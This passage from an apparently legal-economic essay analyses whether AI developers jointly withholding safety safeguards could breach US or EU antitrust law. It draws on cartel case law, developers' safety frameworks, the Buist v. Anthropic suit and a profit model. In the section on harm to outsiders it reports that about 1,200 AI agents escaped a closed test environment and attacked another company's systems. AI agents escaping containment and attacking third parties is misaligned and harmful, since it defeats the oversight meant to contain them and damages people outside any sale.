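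On 6 October 2026 Anthropic opened a wider programme in which security teams can apply for one of three levels of access (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). Existing members move to a level called Specialized Access. A critic could argue that Anthropic could have taken applications in April. Anthropic could reply that the first members needed a head start to repair their software and that it did not have to find the least restrictive arrangement. The wider programme reduces the antitrust risk as long as Anthropic judges applicants by their work and their security, and doesn't let existing members decide whether a competitor gets in.

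## Telling an agreement from parallel conduct

The judges in the SawStop case disagreed about whether the saw makers' refusals could be explained without an agreement. The same question would arise if none of the three imaginary developers, A, B and C, used a weapons filter. A hospital would have no protected model to buy, and the public would face the same danger, whether the developers had agreed to leave the filter out or had each decided alone. But only an agreement or a concerted practice could violate Section 1 or Article 101.

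In a small market, developers can easily make the same decision independently. Suppose the filter costs each developer $1 million a month to run, and a developer that offers it alone earns an extra $3 million a month until its rivals offer it too. If A thinks B and C will follow after two months, it expects to earn an extra $6 million in the first year and spend $12 million. B and C can make the same calculation, so all three decide against deploying the filter without needing to discuss it.

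In 1962 Donald Turner, who later ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that the law should not cover this kind of behaviour, because a court could hardly order a company to ignore how its rivals will respond. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that sellers who knowingly keep prices up together have in effect agreed, and that penalties could deter them. American courts have largely sided with Turner. Posner followed that approach as an appeals judge in 2015, when he ruled for four mobile phone companies accused of fixing the price of text messages.

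### The American test

In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), a cinema in a Baltimore suburb asked the major film distributors for new releases, and all of them refused. They preferred to give new films to the large downtown cinemas, which drew bigger audiences. A jury found no conspiracy, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the verdict. The Court held that parallel behaviour could be evidence of an agreement, but that it did not prove one conclusively and was not an offence in itself.

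In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff at trial also needs evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the companies acted independently. It described an agreement as "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". Monsanto, which made weedkillers, had stopped supplying a distributor that sold at a discount, after other distributors complained. The distributor still won, partly because Monsanto had pressed other distributors to keep to its suggested prices and at least one had given in. The case concerned a supplier and its distributors, but courts apply the same test to competitors.

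A plaintiff has to survive a motion to dismiss before it can demand the defendants' internal documents. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone customers accused the regional companies formed from the old AT&T monopoly of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court threw out the complaint because the facts it alleged did not make an agreement plausible. Each company might have stayed in its own territory because it was used to a monopoly there and expected its neighbours to stay in theirs.

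*Twombly* is an awkward precedent for allegations of joint withholding because it also concerned inaction. A sudden change is easier to explain by an agreement than continued inaction is. If companies A, B and C had all run filters for two years and then switched them off in the same week for no visible reason, a judge would probably want to know more. If they had never run filters, the judge could suppose that each had found them too expensive.

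### Motive, self-interest, opportunity and communications

American courts look for additional facts, called "plus factors", to distinguish an agreement from independent decisions that match. Motive is usually weak evidence, because every company would like to save money and face weaker competition. It is stronger evidence when a company benefits only if its rivals act the same way, as in SawStop's theory about injury claims.

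Acts against a company's own interest are better evidence. In the example above, suppose B and C would need eight months to match A's filter. A could then earn an extra $24 million for $12 million in costs, so its refusal to deploy the filter would be hard to explain unless it expected the others to hold back too. A might still have had another reason, such as fear that the filter would offend customers by blocking legitimate questions. A claimant would want A's internal forecasts, and would have a much stronger case if engineers had recommended deployment and an executive had overruled them after a meeting with B.

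An opportunity to agree is, by itself, weak evidence of an agreement. In a 2015 case about advertised guitar prices, the Ninth Circuit appeals court, whose rulings bind federal judges in California, held that attending trade association meetings does not suggest an illegal agreement, even if members exchange information and advocate strategies there. By that standard, membership in the Frontier Model Forum would be very weak evidence of an agreement to withhold safety techniques.

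Messages between competitors are stronger evidence of an agreement than one company's internal documents, even damaging ones. In the text-message case, a T-Mobile executive had called a price increase "colusive" [sic] in an email. Posner gave the email little weight because there was no evidence that the executive had been in contact with anyone at the other companies. An email from A's safety chief complaining that "everyone has quietly dropped this" would have the same weakness. A message in which B asked A whether it was "still holding off" would be much more useful to a claimant, particularly if A replied.

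Companies can also agree without negotiating. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients. He demanded that they restrict how cheaper cinemas showed their films, and they largely complied. Each knew the plan would work only if the others joined. The Supreme Court held that knowing of the invitation to act together and going along with it was enough to establish an agreement.

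### Concerted practices in the EU

EU law also lets companies "adapt themselves intelligently" to their competitors' existing and expected conduct, as the Court of Justice accepted in its 1975 *Suiker Unie* judgment on sugar cartels. But the court forbade contact between competitors that influences what a rival will do or reveals what a company intends to do, so companies can engage in a concerted practice without promising each other anything.

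In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the Court of Justice held that one meeting between competitors could be enough for a concerted practice. Representatives of five Dutch mobile phone operators had met in June 2001 and discussed cutting the standard payments they made to dealers for signing up customers. The Court also confirmed that companies that exchange such information and stay in the market are presumed to use it when deciding what to do, unless they prove otherwise.

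In *Eturas* (2016), the Court considered when silence can count as taking part in collusion. The administrator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system messaged the travel agencies that used it to announce a 3% cap on online discounts, and changed the software to apply the cap. The Court held that an authority could presume that an agency that knew of the message had taken part, unless the agency had publicly distanced itself from the cap, reported it to the authorities or offered other evidence that it had not taken part, such as regularly giving bigger discounts. Sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency knew of it.

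Suppose A's representative tells B and C at a technical meeting that A will not put a filter on its agents before the spring. B and C don't reply, and none of the three deploys a filter until then. In the US, a claimant would have some evidence of an invitation but would still have to persuade a court that B and C had accepted it. In the EU, B and C would have to explain themselves. They could have avoided this by objecting at the meeting and having the objection recorded, or B could have deployed its own filter in January, much like an agency ignoring the discount cap.

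The European test is also demanding when the firms have had no contact. In the *Wood Pulp* case (1993), producers announced their prices to customers every quarter, often through the trade press, and the prices tended to match. The Court of Justice held that parallel conduct proves a concerted practice only if no other explanation is plausible. It found that customers wanted the announcements, and that the structure of the market could explain the similar prices.

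### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Frontier developers publish policies that describe which safeguards they will use as their models become more dangerous. Several have made some of their commitments depend on what competitors do. Customers and competitors can both read these policies, so these conditions might be an ordinary response to the market or a way of proposing lower standards to a rival.

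Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

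In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind observed that some precautions do much less good if only one company takes them. Strong protection against the theft of one company's model, for example, does little for the public if criminals can steal an equally capable model from another. Google DeepMind said that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

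In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. It dropped its earlier pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

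The closest American precedent on whether such statements invite collusion is a 2006 FTC order against Valassis, one of only two companies that published the coupon booklets inserted in American Sunday newspapers. The two had been fighting a price war. In July 2004 the chief executive of Valassis told stock analysts on a public call that the company would raise its prices to a stated level and stop pursuing its rival's customers. He said Valassis would watch the rival's response and resume the price war if the rival kept pursuing its customers.

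The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude but did not allege that the rival had accepted. Section 1 requires an agreement, so the FTC relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair methods of competition. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5. It alleged that Valassis had no legitimate business reason to reveal so much detail about its plans. Valassis accepted a consent order, so no court reviewed the theory.

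The safety policies differ from the Valassis announcement in several ways. Customers, officials and researchers have good reasons to want them, and a California law has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. The clauses also do not specify a date, a safeguard to be dropped or a particular rival that should respond. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards must stay stronger than the less careful developer's is evidence against collusion, since a company proposing a common low standard would not normally promise to exceed it.

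The likely effect of a conditional clause depends on what customers want. Suppose B announces that it may remove its filter if A removes one first. If most customers want fewer blocked requests, the announcement discourages A from going first, because B would soon match it and A would gain nothing. But if many customers want protection, A would normally lose business by removing its filter, and it can infer from the announcement that the loss may be brief. The clause makes a joint reduction in safety easier only in the second case.

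On their own, the published clauses therefore look more like adaptation than invitations. An announcement would look more like an invitation if B said it would leave its agent filter off until June, watch whether A did the same, and offer the filter free to A's customers if A turned its own on. That would closely resemble the Valassis announcement, with a safeguard in place of a price. Even a vague clause could become useful evidence of an agreement if A and B discussed it privately and then removed the same filter.

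European law might cover somewhat more conduct. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, a company that makes a genuinely public announcement is not usually colluding, but competitors who answer one another's announcements may be working towards a common understanding. If A, B and C all revised their policies within a few weeks, each citing the others' changes, the Commission might investigate the exchange as a whole. The developers could reply that each had to respond to a real change in the risks, and the Commission would then have to show that this explanation was implausible.

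### Buist v. Anthropic

*Buist v. Anthropic*, filed in the federal court for the Northern District of California on 18 September 2026, is the first known antitrust case to test public statements about AI safety. The defendants are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, the plaintiffs are four AI users in Florida and California who want to represent a nationwide group of paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini.

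The plaintiffs allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of their models, but do not claim that the companies held back safety techniques. They say slower progress makes a paid subscription less valuable than it would have been under competition, and they are asking for an injunction and triple damages. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They argue that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

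In an essay on 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for industry-wide cooperation to slow AI progress. The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer, and supportive responses that day from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as acceptance. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs trace the coordination to July, when senior employees of several developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The statement asked governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

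Three days after the essay, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs also rely on Amodei's remark that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver, and on Altman's reply that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. They present these remarks as proof that the companies understood the legal risk and went ahead. Stan reports that the complaint cites no internal documents, minutes or confidential witnesses.

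*Interstate Circuit* helps the plaintiffs because Amodei publicly proposed that competitors act together, each of the others knew about the proposal, and their leaders endorsed it within hours. Lehane's remark also confirms that three of the four companies were in contact about safety, which is stronger evidence than a mere opportunity to talk. The remark is much weaker evidence about SpaceXAI, and it doesn't show what the companies discussed. They could have spent those weeks comparing tests for dangerous capabilities.

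The companies' best answer may be that agreeing with an opinion is different from agreeing to do something. Musk responded with a post reading "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Altman went further, but his specific pledge was to match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI can do that without slowing its models. A court applying *Monsanto* would ask what each company had committed to slow, and the public statements contain no figure or date.

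The request for a waiver is also ambiguous. A company might ask for permission because it has already done something doubtful, or because it won't act without permission. In *Twombly*, the customers quoted a telephone executive as saying that entering a neighbour's territory "might be a good way to turn a quick dollar" but would not be right. The Supreme Court looked at the source newspaper article, in which he also said that the economics were poor. The judge in *Buist* could likewise read the whole of Amodei's essay before deciding whether it described an existing plan or one that still needed government help.

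Anthropic's later conduct can support either side. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the company as telling prospective investors in October 2026 that it would admit outside evaluators unilaterally but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. The plaintiffs could argue that slowing down without an agreement would therefore be against Anthropic's interest. Anthropic could answer that it was still waiting for the others to join and so had not yet agreed with them.

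Twelve days after the *Buist* complaint, another judge rejected an antitrust theory because it lacked an agreement. Chegg, an education company, and Penske Media, a publisher, claimed that Google had agreed to send them visitors in return for their content. Judge Amit Mehta in Washington wrote that "an expectation is not an agreement", according to The Business Times's *Google wins dismissal of Chegg, Penske Media lawsuits over AI overviews*. Search Engine Journal's *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims* reports that the publishers had not described any communications negotiating such a deal. The ruling does not bind the court in California, and it concerned a company's dealings with its suppliers. The *Buist* plaintiffs can also point to public replies and private talks, but they too have to show more than that each company expected the others to slow down.

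The defendants did not immediately comment when the plaintiffs filed the case. SpaceXAI later asked to separate its case from the other defendants' and to move the claims against it to private arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed both requests on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI split off (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision was procedural. As of December 2026, the court was not known to have ruled on whether the public statements could amount to an agreement.

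### Public statements in a withholding case

If the *Buist* complaint survives a motion to dismiss, a claimant in a withholding case could try to show an agreement using similar material. Suppose A's chief executive writes that no developer should put filters on its agents until the technology improves. B's chief executive replies that A is right, C's chief executive promises to "take the same approach", and a spokesman for B mentions that the three have been talking for weeks. None of them then deploys a filter. This claim would be stronger than the one in *Buist* in one respect, because outsiders can check whether a filter is running, whereas nobody can easily tell how fast a model would have improved.

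But developers are much less likely to announce an agreement to withhold a safeguard than an agreement to slow down. Executives may win praise for slowing down to make AI safer, but would expect criticism for leaving out a working safeguard to save money. The saw makers' alleged understanding was supposed to leave no paper trail. A ruling for the *Buist* plaintiffs might therefore help mainly in cases where developers disguise withholding as caution, for example by jointly claiming that filters are not yet reliable when their own tests show otherwise.

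If the court instead decides that the executives only expressed opinions, conditional clauses in safety policies would by themselves be even weaker evidence of an agreement, since the developers publish them separately and phrase them as possibilities. A claimant would need a leaked message, testimony from a former employee, or conduct that makes little sense without an agreement.

A ruling based on public endorsements alone might also lead executives to stop supporting a competitor's safety proposals in public. They might discuss the proposals only in private, where customers and officials could not judge whether they were planning to add safeguards or leave them out.

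## How joint withholding harms competition

A claimant who proved that A, B and C had agreed to leave out their weapons filters might still lose, because they would also have to show harm to competition unless a court applied the per se rule or treated the agreement as a restriction by object. The argument for harm has four premises, each open to a serious objection: safety is part of a product's quality, some buyers consider it when choosing a product, competition for those buyers pushes developers to adopt safety techniques, and an agreement to withhold those techniques removes that pressure.

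### Safety as part of quality

American law accepts the general idea that safety is part of quality. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court listed safety, service and durability among the things that improve when buyers can choose between competing offers. Some AI safety techniques are plainly part of a product's quality. For example, a company that lets an AI agent work on its customer records will want a monitor that stops the agent from deleting them. David Sacks, a leader of President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, wrote in September 2026 that the market "already punishes models that behave in unpredictable or unauthorized ways", according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He gave no figures, but the claim is plausible for failures that hurt the customer.

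A weapons filter is a harder case because it mainly protects strangers, and a customer may notice it only when it blocks a request. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured how users react to refusals by comparing what they did after a chatbot answered a question with what they did after it refused a nearly identical one. The data came from logs of real conversations with 15 older models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Thirteen combinations of a model and a set of logs had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect.

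A, B and C could also cite other research to argue that a model without a filter is the better product. Kireyev cites a 2025 analysis of about 50,000 votes between pairs of chatbot answers, in which refusing on ethical grounds cut an answer's chance of winning from 36% to 8%. In an experiment reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people were less satisfied with refusals than with answers the chatbot had made up.

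Customers can dislike refusals without disliking a product that has a filter. Most of a bank's staff, for example, will never ask anything that a weapons filter should block. Developers can also make refusals less annoying. When refusals were rare, an explanation raised the average satisfaction score for a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reports that how a chatbot responded accounted for about 22% of the variation in users' judgments of whether the response was ethically appropriate, while the user's intent accounted for almost none. B could therefore win customers by offering a filter that blocks fewer legitimate questions and better explanations for refusals. An agreement to stop work on filters would prevent that improvement too.

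### Whether buyers choose on safety

According to Clubic, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has argued that developers have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. Surveys support a weaker version of this claim.

Business buyers care a great deal about some kinds of protection. Morning Consult surveyed 3,003 American business decision makers in July 2026 for *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), including 500 at companies with at least 5,000 employees. In that group, 75% called security, privacy and data handling very important when deciding whether to keep or change an AI platform, compared with 78% for accuracy and 52% for total cost. Among the largest companies that had changed their AI setup in the past year, 48% gave security, privacy or data governance as a major reason, and 22% gave lower cost.

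Sellers may be slower than buyers to see the value of safeguards. *AI Vendor Race* (Lee, 2026), an abstract from the research firm Gartner, reports that technology chief executives rank AI security and risk lowest among their urgent priorities. Lee advises them to add safeguards because reassured buyers close deals faster.

Individual customers are less likely to act on their concerns. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Among people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trustworthiness, 59% put Claude higher. Yet 58% of all users relied mainly on ChatGPT and only 7% on Claude. More than 80% were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Roughly 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations.

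The main weakness of this evidence is that it concerns the buyer's own protection. A company that fears for its trade secrets may not care whether the same model helps someone else build a weapon. Zou also asked users to choose between hypothetical plans and found they would pay about $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations. Human review is one way developers check for misuse, so some buyers may pay to avoid a safety technique.

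Evidence of customer demand is fairly good for security controls that protect business customers, but thin for weapons filters. A hospital might still want a weapons filter because it worries about lawsuits or its reputation. In the Morning Consult survey, 73% of decision makers at the largest companies called legal, risk and compliance requirements very important, but the survey didn't test whether those concerns lead companies to want weapons filters.

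### Whether rivalry makes developers adopt

Many people in the industry think competition works against safety. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view among developers that progress may soon need to slow, but that none of them can risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each participant's best individual choice leaves them all worse off. Felstead accepts that the market or fear of regulators may make safety profitable, but thinks the race can distort that calculation.

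Adding a filter usually costs a developer much less than delaying its next model, so the developer may decide differently about the two. The decision about the filter depends on how much business it would bring in compared with its cost. The following example illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose customers spend $90 billion a year on frontier models, and A, B and C each have a third of the market. Each sells $30 billion and keeps 40% of that as profit, or $12 billion. A filter costs each developer that uses it $1 billion a year. Prices and total sales stay the same, so a filter can only move customers from one developer to another:

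change in a developer's market share = *d* × (its own adoption − the average adoption of its two rivals)

Adoption is 1 for a developer that uses a filter and 0 for one that doesn't. *d* measures how strongly buyers respond to adoption, and here it is 5 percentage points. If only A adopts, it gains 5 points of market share, and B and C lose 2.5 each. Each point is worth $0.9 billion in sales and $0.36 billion in profit, so A gains $1.8 billion in profit.

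| Developers using a filter | Annual profit of each that uses one | Annual profit of each that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $12.0 billion |
| One | $12.8 billion | $11.1 billion |
| Two | $11.9 billion | $10.2 billion |
| All three | $11.0 billion | – |

Adopting a filter raises A's profit by $0.8 billion whatever its rivals do, because it adds $1.8 billion before the filter's $1 billion cost. A's profit rises from $12.0 billion to $12.8 billion if neither rival has a filter, from $11.1 billion to $11.9 billion if one does, and from $10.2 billion to $11.0 billion if both do. B and C face the same choice, so all three adopt.

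Once all three developers have adopted a filter, each again has a third of the market but has paid for the filter, so each earns $11 billion, $1 billion less than if none had adopted one. This is also a prisoner's dilemma, but here competition makes the developers safer and less profitable.

### What an agreement removes

If A, B and C agreed to leave out the filters, together they would save $3 billion a year without losing sales to one another. Each could still gain $0.8 billion by secretly breaking the agreement. They would therefore have a reason to watch one another and complain about cheating, as some carmakers did under the recycling agreement.

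The developers' best answer is that they would have left out the filters anyway. Whether this is true depends on *d*. A developer adopts only if the profit from its extra customers exceeds the cost of the filter, or, in billions of dollars:

0.4 × 90 × *d* > 1

The threshold is 1/36 of the market, or about 2.8 percentage points. At 2 points, A would gain $0.72 billion from new customers and pay $1 billion for the filter. No developer would adopt it, so the developers would not need an agreement to prevent adoption. A model in *Green antitrust conundrum* (2024) gives a similar result for clean technology. Customers' environmental awareness may be enough to make companies adopt the technology if it is cheap enough, but not if it is expensive.

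A claimant would have to show that *d* was probably above the threshold. The agreement itself would be some evidence, since companies have little reason to promise not to do something that none of them would do anyway. But they might agree because they are unsure how buyers would respond and want insurance, or because they are worried about penalties rather than sales. *Colluding against Environmental Regulation* (Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a study of the German diesel cartel, assumes that a carmaker always loses profitable sales by cleaning its exhaust more thoroughly. In its model, companies gain from agreeing to clean less only if the agreement lowers the penalties they expect. It could do so by spreading the blame, leaving no compliant rival with a reason to report the others, or making one company's small tank look less suspicious.

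A, B and C could have the same motive. Suppose *d* is 2 but A would still adopt a filter because it fears that a court or regulator would blame it for an attack. If A knew that B and C would also go without a filter, it might feel safe omitting its own. The threshold of 2.8 points is based only on sales, so an agreement could still make a difference when *d* is below it.

A *d* of 5 would not prove an agreement either, because the calculation holds the rivals' choices fixed. If A expected B and C to match its filter in less than about 6.7 months, it would expect to lose money over the first year and might hold back without any agreement.

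The result also depends on total sales staying the same. If filters on all three models brought in more than $7.5 billion of new business a year, the extra profit would exceed the $3 billion cost. An agreement to withhold makes most sense when safety moves existing customers between developers and attracts few new ones.

A developer outside the agreement could try to win the disappointed buyers. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. A buyer who wanted a filter might accept that gap in a model that drafts letters, but probably not in one that searches for software weaknesses. A claimant would have to ask how many buyers would switch.

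### Measuring the effect when buyers cannot see safety

At the threshold, A would need to win only $2.5 billion in sales, because 40% of that equals the cost of the filter. A few large government or hospital contracts might be enough, so the claimant would not have to show that most buyers care about filters.

Surveys are poor evidence of how many sales would move. A respondent can call a dozen factors very important and still never switch suppliers. Internal sales forecasts and records of contracts that A lost because it had no filter would be better evidence. Sales after B introduced a filter in one country could also help, if B didn't change its prices or release a new model at the same time.

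Buyers can respond only to differences they can see. In the example, suppose that the buyers who would change developer for a filter account for 5 points of the market, but only half of them, by spending, can tell which model has a good one. Then *d* is effectively 2.5, and each developer drops its filter without any agreement. To break even on keeping the filter, a developer needs about 56% of these buyers to be able to tell, because 56% of 5 points is 2.8. Zou's finding that people were ignorant about data use suggests that the share among private customers could easily be lower.

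A, B and C could therefore drop their filters just by agreeing to hide test results. Once buyers could no longer compare the models, none of them would gain enough customers to pay for a filter. An economist who measured *d* afterwards would find 2.5 and might conclude that no agreement had been needed. The right comparison is what buyers would have done if they had seen the results.

If buyers could never see the difference, each developer might leave out the filter independently. A trustworthy public test would then help more than competition law, by giving developers something to gain from being safer.

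### Harm to people who are not customers

The example leaves out people who might suffer because a model has no filter. They may never have bought anything from A, B or C, and they can't protect themselves by choosing a safer developer.

An AI system can harm outsiders. According to Holland & Knight, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped a closed test environment in July 2026, and hundreds attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nothing suggests that an agreement between developers caused the attack. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), lawmakers warned that much of society's digital infrastructure is at risk if researchers can't reliably prevent such behaviour.

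Suppose, again with an invented figure, that filters on all three models would prevent $10 billion of damage to outsiders each year. If the developers agreed to leave the filters out, they would save $3 billion and outsiders would lose $10 billion. But if *d* were only 2 and the developers had no other reason to adopt the filters, outsiders would lose the same amount without any agreement. The size of the public danger therefore doesn't show whether competition has been harmed.

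In the opposite case, an agreement benefits buyers but harms outsiders. In the published diesel study, Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimated that the carmakers' collusion left both car buyers and manufacturers better off, because smaller AdBlue tanks were cheaper and left more room for luggage. In the 2023 draft, Alé-Chilet and colleagues estimated that tanks big enough to meet the pollution limit would have taken up luggage space worth €230 per car to buyers. But the harm from the extra pollution outweighed these gains, with an estimated net loss to society of €1.57 billion to €5.57 billion in the published study.

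These figures depend on what the carmakers would have done without colluding, which nobody could observe. The study also treats most diesel cars as breaking the pollution limit, although the European Commission did not decide whether they did. Still, the study shows how a test that counted only the effects on buyers could miss the harm, or even count the collusion as a benefit.

An agreement to withhold a weapons filter could be hard to challenge in American courts, because judges applying the rule of reason look first for harm to consumers in the relevant market. If most buyers preferred faster models with fewer refusals, A, B and C could argue that their agreement gave customers what they wanted. A victim of misuse would also find it hard to prove an injury that antitrust law recognises. Buyers' preferences would be less of an obstacle for the European Commission if it could establish a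 restriction by object.

The narrow test is easier for judges to apply, because they know how to examine prices and sales but have less experience weighing luggage space against damage to other people's lungs. If harm to outsiders could make an agreement illegal, companies would also argue that benefits to outsiders should justify one. A price-fixing cartel, for example, could promise to spend its profits on safety. But the narrow test also lets companies jointly harm people who have no influence as customers, and Alé-Chilet and colleagues argue that antitrust authorities should take that kind of harm into account.

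In a 2022 summary of the research, Alé-Chilet and colleagues suggest adding fines for joint conduct to environmental laws instead. A legislature could similarly set higher penalties for AI developers that agree to break a safety law. The penalties would apply even if the victims were not customers, and a regulator would not have to measure *d*. But they would not cover an agreement to do no more than the safety law required.

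## When safety or security can justify withholding

Even if a claimant proves harm to competition under the rule of reason, the developers can still try to justify their agreement. A, B and C might say that their weapons filters were not ready, or that publishing the design would have helped attackers. American courts accept a justification only if the defendants explain how their agreement makes competition work better, for example by allowing a product that no company could offer alone, so they reject the argument that competition itself is too dangerous.

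### The engineers' ban on bidding

The rule comes from a case about the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consulting engineers. A clause the society adopted in 1964 barred members from giving a prospective client any price information that would let the client compare engineers. The client had to choose an engineer by background and reputation before the two could discuss a fee. If they failed to agree, the client could approach another engineer.

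The government sued in 1972. The society admitted the ban but argued that it protected the public, because engineers bidding against one another would offer the lowest possible price and then do inferior, dangerous work. The trial court struck down the ban without deciding whether competition had ever led to unsafe engineering.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the trial court did not have to decide whether competitive bidding would lead to dangerous engineering work. The Court explained that the rule of reason considers only a restraint's effect on competition, not every reasonable argument for it. It called the society's safety defence of its ban on competitive bidding "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The ban could prevent cheap and dangerous work only by keeping fees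 up, so in defending it on safety grounds, the society practically admitted that it harmed competition.

The justices also refused to make an exception for dangerous products. Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm if made badly, so the exception would have covered much of the economy. An industry that believes it is unsuited to competition has to persuade Congress to change the law.

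The judgment did not restrict individual decisions. A client could still ignore price, and an engineer could still refuse to quote one before understanding the job. The society could also ask the trial court to allow a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. Only five justices joined the whole opinion. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, agreed that the ban was illegal but wanted to leave professions more room for ethical rules.

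### The dentists' X-rays

The Indiana dentists' case is closer to joint withholding, because they agreed to hold back something their customers wanted. In the 1970s dental insurers were trying to control costs by paying only for the cheapest adequate treatment, and they asked dentists for X-rays to check claims. In 1976 fewer than 100 dentists formed a federation that forbade its members to send X-rays to insurers. They called it a union, hoping to avoid antitrust liability. The federation included nearly all the dental specialists around Anderson and about two-thirds of the dentists around Lafayette, and insurers there could not get the X-rays.

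The dentists said they withheld X-rays to protect patients, because an X-ray does not show everything a dentist learns from an examination, and an insurer who relied on one might refuse to pay for necessary treatment. This concern was plausible, but a founder of the federation had given a different reason, "The name of the game is money," in a 1974 presentation.

In *Federal Trade Commission v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the FTC's order that the federation stop withholding what insurers asked for. The Court applied the rule of reason but needed little analysis of the market, because the insurers had actually been unable to get it. The FTC did not have to prove that anyone had paid more for treatment.

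The quality-of-care defence failed on the law because it relied on the assumption that customers with more information would make dangerous choices. The engineers had made a similar assumption about clients who could compare prices. The defence also failed on the facts. The dentists had not identified any patient harmed by an insurer's decision. The insurers' clerks could approve claims, but only a licensed dentist working for the insurer could recommend refusing one. Calling X-rays useless to insurers was no defence either, because the justices reasoned that insurers would soon stop asking for them if that were true.

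The factual finding leaves some doubt about how broadly the judgment applies. In a reply brief published by the U.S. Department of Justice, the FTC's lawyers had argued that the Court need not decide how antitrust law should treat claims about quality of care, because the dentists had offered no facts to support theirs. The justices decided the legal point anyway, but they also wrote that the evidence would have been too weak "even if" such a concern could sometimes justify a restraint.

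### Why the rule also troubles cautious developers

A, B and C could not justify joint withholding by calling the filter too expensive or immature. Each can leave out an expensive filter on its own, and hospitals that try a bad one can stop paying for it. Immaturity may help the developers earlier in the case, because it could explain why each would have made the same decision independently or show that customers lost nothing of value. But once the claimant has proved an agreement and harm, developers who argue immaturity would be repeating the dentists' mistake of deciding for their customers.

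The rule is just as much a problem for developers who restrain themselves to protect the public. Suppose A, B and C promise one another not to sell a frontier model without a weapons filter, because each fears that competition would otherwise force it to drop its own. Their promise makes the public safer, but it rests on the engineers' premise that competition tempts companies to do dangerous work. It also deprives some customers of a faster, unfiltered model they would have preferred.

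Felstead sees the engineers' case as an obstacle to joint pauses for the same reason. He adds that a court might be more lenient with AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who take no part in any sale. The scale of the danger might well influence a judge, but a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, and the 1978 opinion expressly mentioned harm to the public.

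Experts disagree about how much room the two cases leave for cooperation on safety. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one unnamed contributor writes that the engineers' case arguably prevents agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. Another thinks the ordinary rule of reason can handle legitimate cooperation but warns that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. These views are compatible if the developers show that their cooperation improves competition, instead of asking a judge to accept less competition in exchange for safety.

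Official sympathy would not by itself protect an agreement to withhold safety techniques. The Indiana dentists claimed that state policy supported them, but the U.S. Supreme Court replied that such a policy protects private collusion only when the state actively supervises the collusion.

### Restraints that support a lawful project

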